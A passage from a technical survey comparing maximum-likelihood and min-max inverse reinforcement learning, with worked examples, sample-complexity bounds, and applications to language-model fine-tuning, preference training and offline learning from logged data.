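At θ = (0, 0) with β = 1, we can work out both constants by hand. The options at every choice in the two-step example are then equally likely, and the expected totals for (x, y) change by the same amounts as in the single demonstration examined earlier. The first choice changes them by (1/8, −1/8) or (−1/8, 1/8). In the half of runs that begin with b, luck changes them by (1/4, −1/4) or (−1/4, 1/4). The second choice moves one total up or down by 1/2, the total for x in a quarter of runs and the total for y in the rest. Squaring and averaging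 these changes gives the following.

| Source | Variance of total for x | Variance of total for y | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 5/64 | 13/64 | −1/64 |
| Luck | 2/64 | 2/64 | −2/64 |
| Both | 7/64 | 15/64 | −3/64 |

The 7/64 in the last row is 1/8 × 7/8, because the agent takes action a in state x in one run out of eight.

With β = 1, the first row is also the Hessian H. Its inverse has 13 and 5 on the diagonal and 1 in the other two places. To get the trace of the product, we multiply matching entries and add them up, counting the covariance twice:

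- choices: (5 × 13 + 13 × 5 − 2 × 1)/64 = 2
- luck: (2 × 13 + 2 × 5 − 2 × 2)/64 = 0.5

The constant is therefore 2 for maximum likelihood and 2.5 for min-max. Reaching an average excess divergence of 0.01 takes about 100 demonstrations with maximum likelihood and about 125 with min-max.

The difference is larger for the other experts in this example.

| Expert's θ | Probability of b | Maximum likelihood | Min-max |
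|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 2 | 2.50 |
| (2, 4) | 0.28 | 2 | 3.19 |
| (4, 2) | 0.72 | 2 | 5.19 |

The expert with θ = (4, 2) gambles in most runs, so min-max needs about 2.6 times as many demonstrations. The expert with θ = (2, 4) gambles less often than the coin-tossing expert, but its choices at step two hardly vary, so luck accounts for a larger share of the variation in its totals.

Min-max's extra error is mostly in its estimate of the difference θy − θx, because when chance after b leads to more visits to x, it leads to fewer visits to y. With a thousand demonstrations from the expert with θ = (2, 4), the standard error of θx is about 0.20 for maximum likelihood and 0.22 for min-max. The standard error of θy − θx is about 0.14 for maximum likelihood and 0.21 for min-max.

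### A limit for every estimator

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can beat the 1/n rate for the squared parameter error, even when the expert is soft-optimal for weights already known to lie in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood. For any estimator and any large enough n, some weights in that neighbourhood give an H-weighted squared error of at least cβd/n with probability at least one half.

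The proof uses at least 8ᵈ candidate weight vectors in an ellipsoid whose radius shrinks as √(βd/n). The candidates are far enough apart that an accurate estimate would identify the right one, but so close that n demonstrations contain too little information to identify it reliably. The constant c in the proof is about 0.00014, so the bound establishes the rate and the dependence on β and d but is little help in estimating how many demonstrations are needed.

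In the well-specified case with deterministic transitions, d\* equals βd, and the upper bound for min-max IRL matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors. With random transitions, the lower bound is still of order βd/n, but the upper bound also includes the luck term. The likelihood's effective dimension suggests that this gap comes from min-max IRL and that a better estimator exists. But the likelihood loss can be nonconvex when transitions are random, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any tractable algorithm is also statistically optimal, even in small tabular problems.

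In small, well-specified problems with large samples, the local search suggested earlier can be a single Newton step on the likelihood loss. The step starts at the min-max estimate and subtracts βH⁻¹ times the gradient. By classical statistics, the result has the same large-sample error as the likelihood optimum.

### What we can guarantee for likelihood

The available guarantee for maximum-likelihood IRL uses the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions over runs,

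Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))²,

with the sum over runs τ. It lies between 0 and 2 and never exceeds the KL divergence. Let the misfit be the trajectory KL divergence from the expert to the best policy in the class, and let M be the logarithm of the largest ratio between the expert's probability of a run and that policy's probability of it. For linear rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the squared Hellinger distance between the expert and the learned policy, up to constant factors, by

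misfit + (1 + M) log(1/δ)/n + (d/n) · log(e + BθAn/(βd)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms.

This bound holds for any sample size, and a more general version covers nonlinear rewards and nonconvex classes. In the well-specified case, the misfit and M are both zero, so the bound falls as d/n up to a logarithmic factor, even with random transitions.

Under misspecification, the bound's weak point is M, which depends on the single worst run. With finitely many states and actions and bounded weights, M is finite and may be small. For the expert who never picks b in x but has the same feature totals as an agent with θ = (2, 4), the largest ratio is about 2.1. With continuous actions, M can be infinite. For example, the best policy in the class might pick a number uniformly between 0 and 1, while the expert picks the square of such a number. The KL divergence is 0.31, but the ratio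 of the densities grows without limit near zero, so the bound is useless.

The min-max guarantee has no such term, since it requires only bounded features. But the likelihood estimate can still be good when its bound is infinite. With unlimited data, both formulations give the same policy, even if the likelihood model is misspecified. For the expert who never picks b in x, the large-sample constants are about 2.0 for likelihood and 3.2 for min-max, so likelihood still does better even though its model is wrong.

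### Comparison with behavioural cloning

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning achieves a 1/n rate even though, unlike IRL, it does not use the transition law. If the expert's policy belongs to a class of N policies, maximum-likelihood fitting gives a squared Hellinger distance of at most 2 log(N/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ, for any horizon and any transitions. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d features, up to normalisation, the squared distance falls as d/n, up to logarithmic factors.

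In the well-specified case, IRL can therefore improve on cloning mainly by searching a smaller class. It suits an expert with a simple reward and a complicated policy, while cloning suits an expert whose policy is easy to describe. In the two-step example, a cloned policy has three free probabilities, so its large-sample constant is 3, compared with 2 for maximum-likelihood IRL. The constant for min-max IRL is 2.5 at θ = (0, 0), which is better than cloning, but it rises to 3.19 at (2, 4) and 5.19 at (4, 2). For those two experts, chance variation in the demonstrations adds more error to min-max IRL than knowing the form of the reward removes.

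Knowing the transition law can also reduce the dependence on the horizon. Foster and colleagues cite earlier work in which this knowledge reduces the required number of demonstrations from order T² to order T^1.5, for problems with a small table of states where each step has its own policy and can earn a reward of up to 1.

The 1/n rate applies to divergences between distributions, but a user may care more about the performance gap, the expert's expected return minus the learner's under some test reward. Foster and colleagues bound this gap by the square root of the squared Hellinger distance times the variance in return due to the expert's choices, plus a smaller term. A deterministic expert has no such variance, so the gap also falls as 1/n. For experts that choose at random, they prove that no imitation method can guarantee better than 1/√n in general, even if it can query the expert during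 training. Soft-optimal experts always choose at random, so a 1/n guarantee on their trajectory divergence usually becomes a 1/√n guarantee on return.

Misspecification makes cloning more sensitive to the horizon. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) assume that the expert's probability for an action is at most W times the probability under any policy in the class. Even with unlimited data, the cloned policy's squared Hellinger distance from the expert can then be about T log W times that of the best policy in the class. The same factor limits M in the likelihood guarantee, because a ratio of W at each step can multiply to Wᵀ over a run. If policies in the class can give zero probability to actions the expert takes, no finite factor holds in the worst case.

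Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that a factor proportional to T is unavoidable for any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, at least when the steps share no parameters. The best policy's squared distance in their construction is only 2⁻ᵀ, so the result may matter less when the misfit is larger. An estimator that compares whole runs keeps the factor constant, but it requires solving a separate min-max problem, which is impractical. Fitting a policy class by likelihood is itself min-max IRL over the corresponding myopic rewards, so every failure of likelihood cloning is also a failure of min-max IRL for some reward class.

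### When the test reward is in the class

Min-max IRL has a guarantee of its own when the test reward belongs to the class that the learner searched. It bounds the performance gap directly, so the learner doesn't need to reproduce the expert's distribution over runs. Suppose the class is convex and compact, so that the order of play doesn't matter, and let Δ be the largest sampling error in the expert's average return under any reward in the class. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the bound in three steps:

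1. Measuring the learner's shortfall against the demonstrations instead of the expert's true average changes it by at most Δ.
2. The learned policy minimises its worst-case shortfall against the demonstrations, minus β times its entropy. Its shortfall is therefore at most that of the expert's own policy, plus β times the difference in entropy.
3. The expert's own policy falls short of the demonstrations only because of sampling error, so by at most Δ.

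The performance gap is therefore at most 2Δ plus β times the range of possible entropies. For linear rewards, Δ is Bθ times the length of the error in the observed feature totals, and Δ falls as 1/√n. The bound does not depend on the misfit or λ.

The entropy term can be large: in the two-step example with β = 1, it is 2 log 2, about 1.39, however many demonstrations there are. Making β proportional to 1/√n preserves the usual rate. Setting β to zero removes the term, but planning with the learned reward may then return a different policy. The term can also greatly overstate the error. If the limit on the weights doesn't bind, the learned policy matches the observed feature totals exactly, and only the sampling error remains.

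The direct bound doesn't mean that min-max IRL is more accurate on average. With a thousand demonstrations from the expert with θ = (2, 4), and returns measured under that same reward, the learner's expected return typically differs from the expert's by about 0.029 for min-max and 0.023 for maximum likelihood. The direct bound's advantage is that it still works when no policy in the class comes close to the expert's distribution. For example, a learner can match the average speed and lane position of a controller that always applies one exact steering angle.

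### Errors that compound

Cloning's worst known failures are also in continuous control. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study smooth, deterministic experts in smooth, deterministic systems that the learner doesn't know. The systems are stable with or without the expert in control, so the effect of a single disturbance dies away exponentially. Even so, on some of these problems, any learned policy that is smooth, apart from noise that doesn't depend on the state, has an execution error that exceeds the best achievable error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon.

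In the proof, the learner faces two possible systems, each with its own expert, and has too little data to tell them apart. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate neither expert. Any smooth policy that imitates well on the demonstrated states therefore destabilises one of the systems, and small errors in that system grow at every step.

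The 1/n result for cloning doesn't contradict this, because it requires the learner to approximate the expert in Hellinger distance. That isn't feasible for deterministic policies with continuous actions, where even a tiny difference in an action, such as a steering angle, gives the maximum distance.

More complex policies can avoid the failure. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations of their difficult system, ordinary cloning with a squared-error loss accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, had smaller errors, and executing several actions at a time without observing the state in between reduced them further. Applying no control still produced smaller errors than every learned policy. Ordinary cloning can also succeed if the expert's demonstrations cover the states widely enough.

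The performance-gap bound for min-max IRL has no exponential factor if the test reward is in the class and the sampling error Δ is small. A planner with access to the dynamics can predict where a policy would drift and how that would change its feature totals. Maximum-likelihood IRL should also avoid the exponential factor in these systems, because with deterministic transitions it is min-max IRL with the observed starting states. Both methods lose this advantage if the learner has to estimate the dynamics from the expert's demonstrations alone. The exponential lower bound then applies to IRL too, if it returns the same kind of smooth policy.

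## Text generation and logged data: two settings that test the result

In text generation, the result of every action is certain, because choosing a token (a word or part of a word) just adds it to the end of the text. The equivalence theorem applies fully in this setting. When a learner works from a hospital's old treatment records, the outcomes of treatments are random and nobody knows their exact probabilities. The learner then can't compute either loss for a restricted class of rewards without first estimating something about the transitions.

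### Writing as a decision process

In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes these dynamics as known, deterministic and tree-structured, so only one path leads to each state. Prompts vary at random, but they affect only the starting state. If the min-max loss uses the prompts in the dataset, it equals β times the likelihood loss for any set of demonstrations and any class of rewards.

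The tree also makes it simple to say what demonstrations can reveal. Potential shaping adds ψ(s) − ψ(s′) at each token, and over a whole response these terms cancel down to ψ(prompt). Shaping can therefore move reward from one token to another, but it changes the total by the same amount for every response to a prompt. By the identity for one run,

total reward of a response = β log p(response | prompt) + V(prompt).

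If an expert writes one answer to a prompt three times as often as another and β = 1, the more frequent answer's total reward is higher by log 3, or about 1.10. The demonstrations don't show which tokens account for the difference, or whether the answers to one prompt have higher rewards than the answers to another.

Supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to train a model on demonstrated responses, maximises the log-probability of the tokens in those responses. This is behavioural cloning, so by the converse theorem it is also min-max IRL over the rewards β log p. Switching from fine-tuning to IRL therefore changes the result only if the developer also changes something else, such as the class of rewards, a penalty or the optimiser.

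Samples from the model itself are not enough to make a difference. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) treats each demonstrated response as better than one that the current model has just written. Swamy and colleagues prove that in a linear version of SPIN, the average update is exactly the supervised one. The extra term is the average gradient of log p over the model's own samples, which is

Σ p(τ) ∇ log p(τ) = ∇ Σ p(τ) = 0.

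In the min-max formulation, J\* is zero for every reward β log p, so no samples are needed to estimate it. With a restricted class of rewards, such as those built from a few features of each response, J\* varies with the reward, and sampling is the practical way to estimate its gradient.

### A penalty on implied rewards

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested IRL on language models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They rewrote the IQ-Learn objective so that the loss for each demonstrated token is

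−log p(a | s) + λ · [ v(s) + log p(a | s) − γ v(s′) ]².

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The square brackets contain the reward that the model's values imply for the token, divided by the entropy weight, so the second term penalises large implied rewards. Setting λ to zero gives plain fine-tuning.

This penalty would often have no effect if v(s) could be set independently for every state. For example, if each prompt has one demonstrated response, we can work back from its last token and set v(s) = γ v(s′) − log p(a | s), which makes every bracket zero without changing any probability. The penalty affects the fitted policy because a neural network shares its parameters across states, so the values can't be set independently. Its effect therefore depends on the network as well as the objective.

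Wulfmeier and colleagues compared the methods on summarisation, translation and school mathematics problems. IQ-Learn matched or slightly beat plain fine-tuning on task scores, most clearly in mathematics, and its responses were more varied. On the smallest subsets of one summarisation dataset, plain fine-tuning overfitted and IQ-Learn did not. These results are evidence for the penalty but not for min-max over likelihood, since the two would still coincide if both included the same suitably scaled penalty.

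GAIL was harder to use because it had to start from an already fine-tuned model and was very difficult to stabilise on PaLM 2. The table gives the time for one training update in milliseconds, and the time to generate a batch of samples, which online methods need as well.

| Model | Likelihood | IQ-Learn | GAIL | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 189 | 196 | 451 | 443 |
| T5-large | 422 | 606 | 1,064 | 1,345 |
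| T5-XL | 1,031 | 1,355 | 1,410 | 1,823 |

Adding the model's own samples to IQ-Learn made the responses more varied but barely improved the model's mathematics scores. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because a model can't delete a token, so practice at recovering from mistakes is of limited use.

They also tested whether the learned rewards could measure quality. The rewards from IQ-Learn, trained partly on the model's own samples, had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard summarisation score, 0.43 with a translation score and 0.17 with correctness in mathematics. The corresponding correlations for plain fine-tuning were −0.05, −0.05 and −0.02.

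The low figures for fine-tuning may partly reflect how the test computes rewards. Without discounting, the implied rewards of a response add up to v(prompt) + log p(response). Fine-tuning leaves v(prompt) arbitrary, because adding the same number to the scores of all tokens changes v without changing any probability. A correlation across many prompts therefore mixes the quality of the responses with an arbitrary offset for each prompt. Comparing responses to the same prompt would remove that offset.

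### Why a reward model can still help

Developers often get better models by first learning a reward and then optimising it, which is puzzling if likelihood and IRL agree on text. Swamy and colleagues study this puzzle with preference data, in which people choose the better of two summaries. They prove that this two-step method gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly if the reward and policy classes match and both optimisations are exact.

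In practice, the online version of the training did much better than the offline version. Both used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The offline version trained on the human choices. The online version first trained a reward model on the same choices, starting from the same checkpoint. It then sampled 25 new summaries per prompt and trained on the ones the reward model ranked best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher across dataset sizes.

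The results counted against several explanations for the benefit of online training. Adding prompts until the online training set was almost three times as large hardly helped, so extra samples alone probably don't make the optimisation easier. Online training improved the offline policy even when all the preference data came from one narrow source, so the benefit didn't depend on varied data for the reward model.

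Their preferred explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. Training may find a relatively simple reward first, and optimising that reward then limits the search to policies that are soft-optimal for simple rewards. If so, the gap should disappear when the reward is no simpler than the policy. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases:

- With summaries of only two words, which need almost no planning, the online version gained about one percentage point at most.
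- With a reward that measured word overlap with a human-written reference summary, it gained nothing. Such a reward model has to store the reference summaries, and a model that has stored them can also write them.

Reward models much smaller than the policy also picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models as large as the policy. This fits the explanation, but the evidence is indirect because none of the experiments measured how complex the learned rewards were. The two special tasks also differ from ordinary summarisation in other ways, including how much room they leave for improvement.

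If the explanation is right, it supports restricting the reward class, which is one of the main arguments for IRL. It doesn't favour min-max over maximum likelihood, since both can search the same restricted class. Swamy and colleagues prove a version of this for preference data. Under suitable assumptions, a likelihood fit over the policies that are soft-optimal for simple rewards gives the same answer as the two-stage procedure.

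### Reading a reward out of a tuned model

IRL can also be used to infer the reward that training instilled in a finished model. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained models to be less toxic and then tried to recover the reward from the models' responses. They treated each response as a single action, so there were no transitions. Each data point paired a response from the tuned model with one from the original model, and the learner fitted a reward that ranked the tuned model's response higher.

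In an ideal case, this comparison identifies the reward. Suppose the training maximised reward R minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, and found the exact optimum. Then

p_tuned(response) ∝ p_original(response) · exp(R(response)/β).

The log ratio of the two probabilities therefore equals R/β, up to a constant for each prompt. Anyone with both models' probabilities can calculate reward differences directly. A fitted reward is still useful when only the responses are available, or when the aim is a simpler description. Patel and colleagues use a weighted sum of features from a frozen language model.

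Their method gives extra weight to pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They report that the recovered rewards worked better for retraining models than those from standard IRL, and reduced toxicity nearly as much as the original training reward. Both methods use the same types of loss, so the gain comes from the emphasis on difficult pairs.

They also prove that requiring a minimum margin on these pairs shrinks the set of possible rewards, but this does little to identify the right one. The difficult pairs are already in the dataset, and without a limit on the weights, any reward that ranks a pair correctly meets the margin once we scale it up enough. The margin therefore rules out ties and small-scale copies of a reward, but not other rewards that rank every pair correctly.

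### Tools and conversations

An assistant that searches the web or talks to people faces random transitions again, because it can choose a question but not the reply. In the two-step example, suppose y means having a customer's order record. Action a looks up the record and always succeeds, while b asks the customer for the details and succeeds half the time. If customers happened to be unusually helpful in the recorded conversations, a min-max estimate would put too much value on having the record, as before.

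The two formulations coincide for plain supervised fine-tuning and differ only when the developer restricts the reward in some other way. Swamy and colleagues predict that online training will have a larger advantage in conversations and agentic tasks because such tasks need more planning, not because the replies are random. The developer doesn't know the probabilities of the replies, so computing the Q-values for a restricted reward requires estimating something about those replies from logs.

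### How errors in the dynamics enter the two losses

Logged data sometimes come from a known environment. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 model of route preferences, which they believe is the largest published application of IRL. It has 360 million parameters, uses data from 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved route quality by 16–24%. A road map supplies the transitions for this model, but the transitions behind medical records and customer histories are unknown.

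Suppose the learner plans with an estimated transition law P̂ instead of the true law P. Let μ be the occupancy measure of the learner's policy and μᴱ the expert's. With unlimited demonstrations, and for small errors, the two losses for a given reward change by about

- min-max loss: Σ μ · (P̂ − P) · V
- β × likelihood loss: Σ (μ − μᴱ) · (P̂ − P) · V

with both sums over steps, states, actions and next states. The min-max loss depends on J\*, so it picks up errors wherever the learner's policy goes. The likelihood loss also contains the average transition residual, which subtracts the errors along the expert's path. If the learner behaves like the expert, the two parts nearly cancel.

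In the two-step example, suppose the learner's model gives b a 0.6 probability of leaving the agent in x, instead of 0.5. At the true reward (2, 4), the min-max loss falls from 0.721 to 0.672, while the likelihood loss rises only to 0.725. The fitted rewards are (1.96, 4.05) for min-max and (2.16, 3.85) for maximum likelihood, so min-max gives the better estimate here even though its loss changes more. The estimate depends on how the error changes the losses of different rewards relative to each other, which can't be determined from the size of the change at one reward.

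### A cautious world model

In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng and colleagues fit a transition model to a separate set of logged transitions and then plan inside it. A planner can exploit the model's errors, so they subtract a penalty from the reward for state-action pairs where the model is uncertain. In the experiments, the model is a group of neural networks, and the penalty depends on the largest uncertainty that any of them predicts.

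They prove that the gap between the likelihood and its min-max surrogate, both computed in this penalised model, is at most a constant times the model's average error on the state-action pairs the expert visits. The transition data therefore need to cover only those pairs for the surrogate to be accurate. When there are few enough states to list in a table, halving the gap takes about four times as many transitions. If the reward is linear in its features, every stationary point of the surrogate has a likelihood close to the maximum.

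This guarantee covers the choice between two objectives in the same learned model. It limits errors along the expert's path (the μᴱ term above), but not errors along the paths the learner's policy takes. The best reward in the learned model can therefore still differ from the expert's real reward. The analysis also averages over the expert's true distribution of runs, so it leaves out the finite-sample gap between the two losses.

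The caution penalty may produce a safer policy, but it can itself distort the reward estimate. Suppose the two-step learner knows the transition law exactly but subtracts 0.5 from the reward for b at step one. The expert, who faces no such penalty, picks b more often than the learner's model predicts for (2, 4). To match the expert's choices, the learner has to make x more attractive. With unlimited demonstrations, both formulations then estimate about (2.5, 3.6) instead of (2, 4).

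Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots. "Medium" transition data come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-expert" data also include expert runs. ValueDICE is an imitation-learning method, and CLARE is another offline IRL method that uses a learned world model. The scores are true rewards averaged over six random seeds.

| Robot and transition data | Zeng and colleagues | Cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE | Expert |
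|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 2,453 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,015 | 3,512 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,350 | 3,512 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium | 7,641 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 841 | 12,175 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium-expert | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 623 | 12,175 |
| Walker, medium | 3,989 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 237 | 5,384 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 960 | 5,384 |

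The method has a clear lead on Half-Cheetah and the highest average on Walker, but another method leads on Hopper with each kind of transition data. Cloning and ValueDICE trained only on the expert demonstrations, without the extra transitions. Zeng and colleagues attribute CLARE's low scores to its attempt to match all the data, including the non-expert runs. None of these comparisons changes only the objective, and the robots' physics is deterministic, so the scores provide very little evidence about likelihood versus min-max.

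### Rewards from classification and regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) avoids building a transition model. Its method, GenPQR, starts from the myopic reward log p (with β = 1). With unlimited data, this reward already achieves the highest possible likelihood. Every other reward with the same policy differs from it by potential shaping, so the remaining step is to choose the potentials.

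GenPQR chooses them by fixing the average reward in each state under an anchor policy, as Hao and colleagues do. Let m(a | s) be the anchor policy and g(s) the average reward under it. In a finite-horizon problem, the potentials then have to satisfy

ψₜ(s) = g(s) + Σ m(a | s) · [ −log pₜ(a | s) + Σ Pₜ(s′ | s, a) · ψₜ₊₁(s′) ].

This equation is linear in the unknown potentials, with no log-sum-exp. Solving it means computing the value of one fixed policy, m, so we don't need to search for a best policy.

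In the two-step example, let m always pick b, and let b's reward be zero. At step two, the potentials are −log 0.119 = 2.127 in x and −log 0.018 = 4.018 in y. At step one, the potential is 1.274 + (2.127 + 4.018)/2 = 4.346. The original rewards follow from these potentials. The reward for a at step two is log 0.881 + 2.127 = 2 in x and log 0.982 + 4.018 = 4 in y, and at step one it is log 0.720 + 4.346 − 4.018 = 0.

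With logged data, a classifier estimates log p, and regressions on the observed next states estimate the average next value. Random variation in those next states averages out as the data grow, but in a limited sample it adds error to the estimated reward, because the learner has to estimate averages that would otherwise be known. This error doesn't affect the fitted policy, because the classifier never uses the next states.

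The method also loses some of the benefit of a restricted reward class. In the two-step example, it lets the reward for a at step one take any value, so it estimates θx less precisely than maximum-likelihood IRL, which also learns about θx from the first choice. The method's error bound also includes a factor of one over the square root of the smallest action probability. This factor is about 7.5 for the expert with θ = (2, 4), and it makes the bound weaker for nearly flawless experts.

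Log p is enough to compare policies in the environment that produced the data, even without the assumption about average rewards, because every reward in the equivalence class gives the same difference in expected return between two policies.

The experiments compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that needs one action with a known reward and many observations of that action. With 200 runs in which that action was rare, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 runs in which it was more common, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. Both methods used the same estimated policy, so the improvement comes from the second stage. The simulated environment had deterministic transitions, so the experiments didn't test how well the regressions average over random ones.

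### When luck enters a squared error

Kang surveys a more direct approach that treats learning from logged data as empirical risk minimisation, which means minimising an average loss over the records. It learns Q-values using two losses, the negative log-likelihood of the observed choices and a measure of how far the Q-values violate the soft Bellman equation. A known reward for one action in each state, as in economists' models, fixes the potentials.

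The second loss is difficult to estimate under random transitions. The Bellman equation uses the average next value, but each record contains only one next state. If we square the difference between a Q-value and the reward plus the observed next value, the expected result (without discounting) is

squared Bellman error + variance of the next value.

Even the correct Q-values have a positive loss, because the transition residual averages to zero but its square doesn't. In the two-step example, the residual after b is 0.946 or −0.946, which adds 0.894 to the loss whenever the expert picks b. The learner can reduce this loss by making x and y look equally valuable.

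The resulting error doesn't shrink with more data. Suppose the learner fixes the reward for b at its true value of zero, leaves the reward for a free at both steps, and weights the two losses equally. With unlimited demonstrations from the expert with θ = (2, 4), it estimates θ as about (3.3, 3.4), so the estimate shows almost none of the expert's preference for y. Given the transition law, maximum-likelihood and min-max IRL would both recover (2, 4).

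The remedy is to estimate the variance and subtract it. A second function ζ(s, a) learns to predict the next value, and its smallest possible mean squared error is the variance:

squared Bellman error = mean squared difference − min over ζ of E[ (V(s′) − ζ(s, a))² ].

Subtracting a minimum turns the problem into a minimisation over Q and a maximisation over ζ. Kang's survey covers GLADIUS, an algorithm that alternates gradient steps on Q and ζ. This is a min-max problem, but the maximisation is over predictions of the next value, whereas in min-max IRL it is over policies.

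The penalty that Wulfmeier and colleagues use also squares a difference between successive values. It needs no correction for ordinary text generation, because each token leads to only one next state. If a developer applied the same formula to recorded conversations and used the observed reply as the next state, the penalty would include the variance of the reply's value. It would favour rewards under which the value changes little with the customer's reply.
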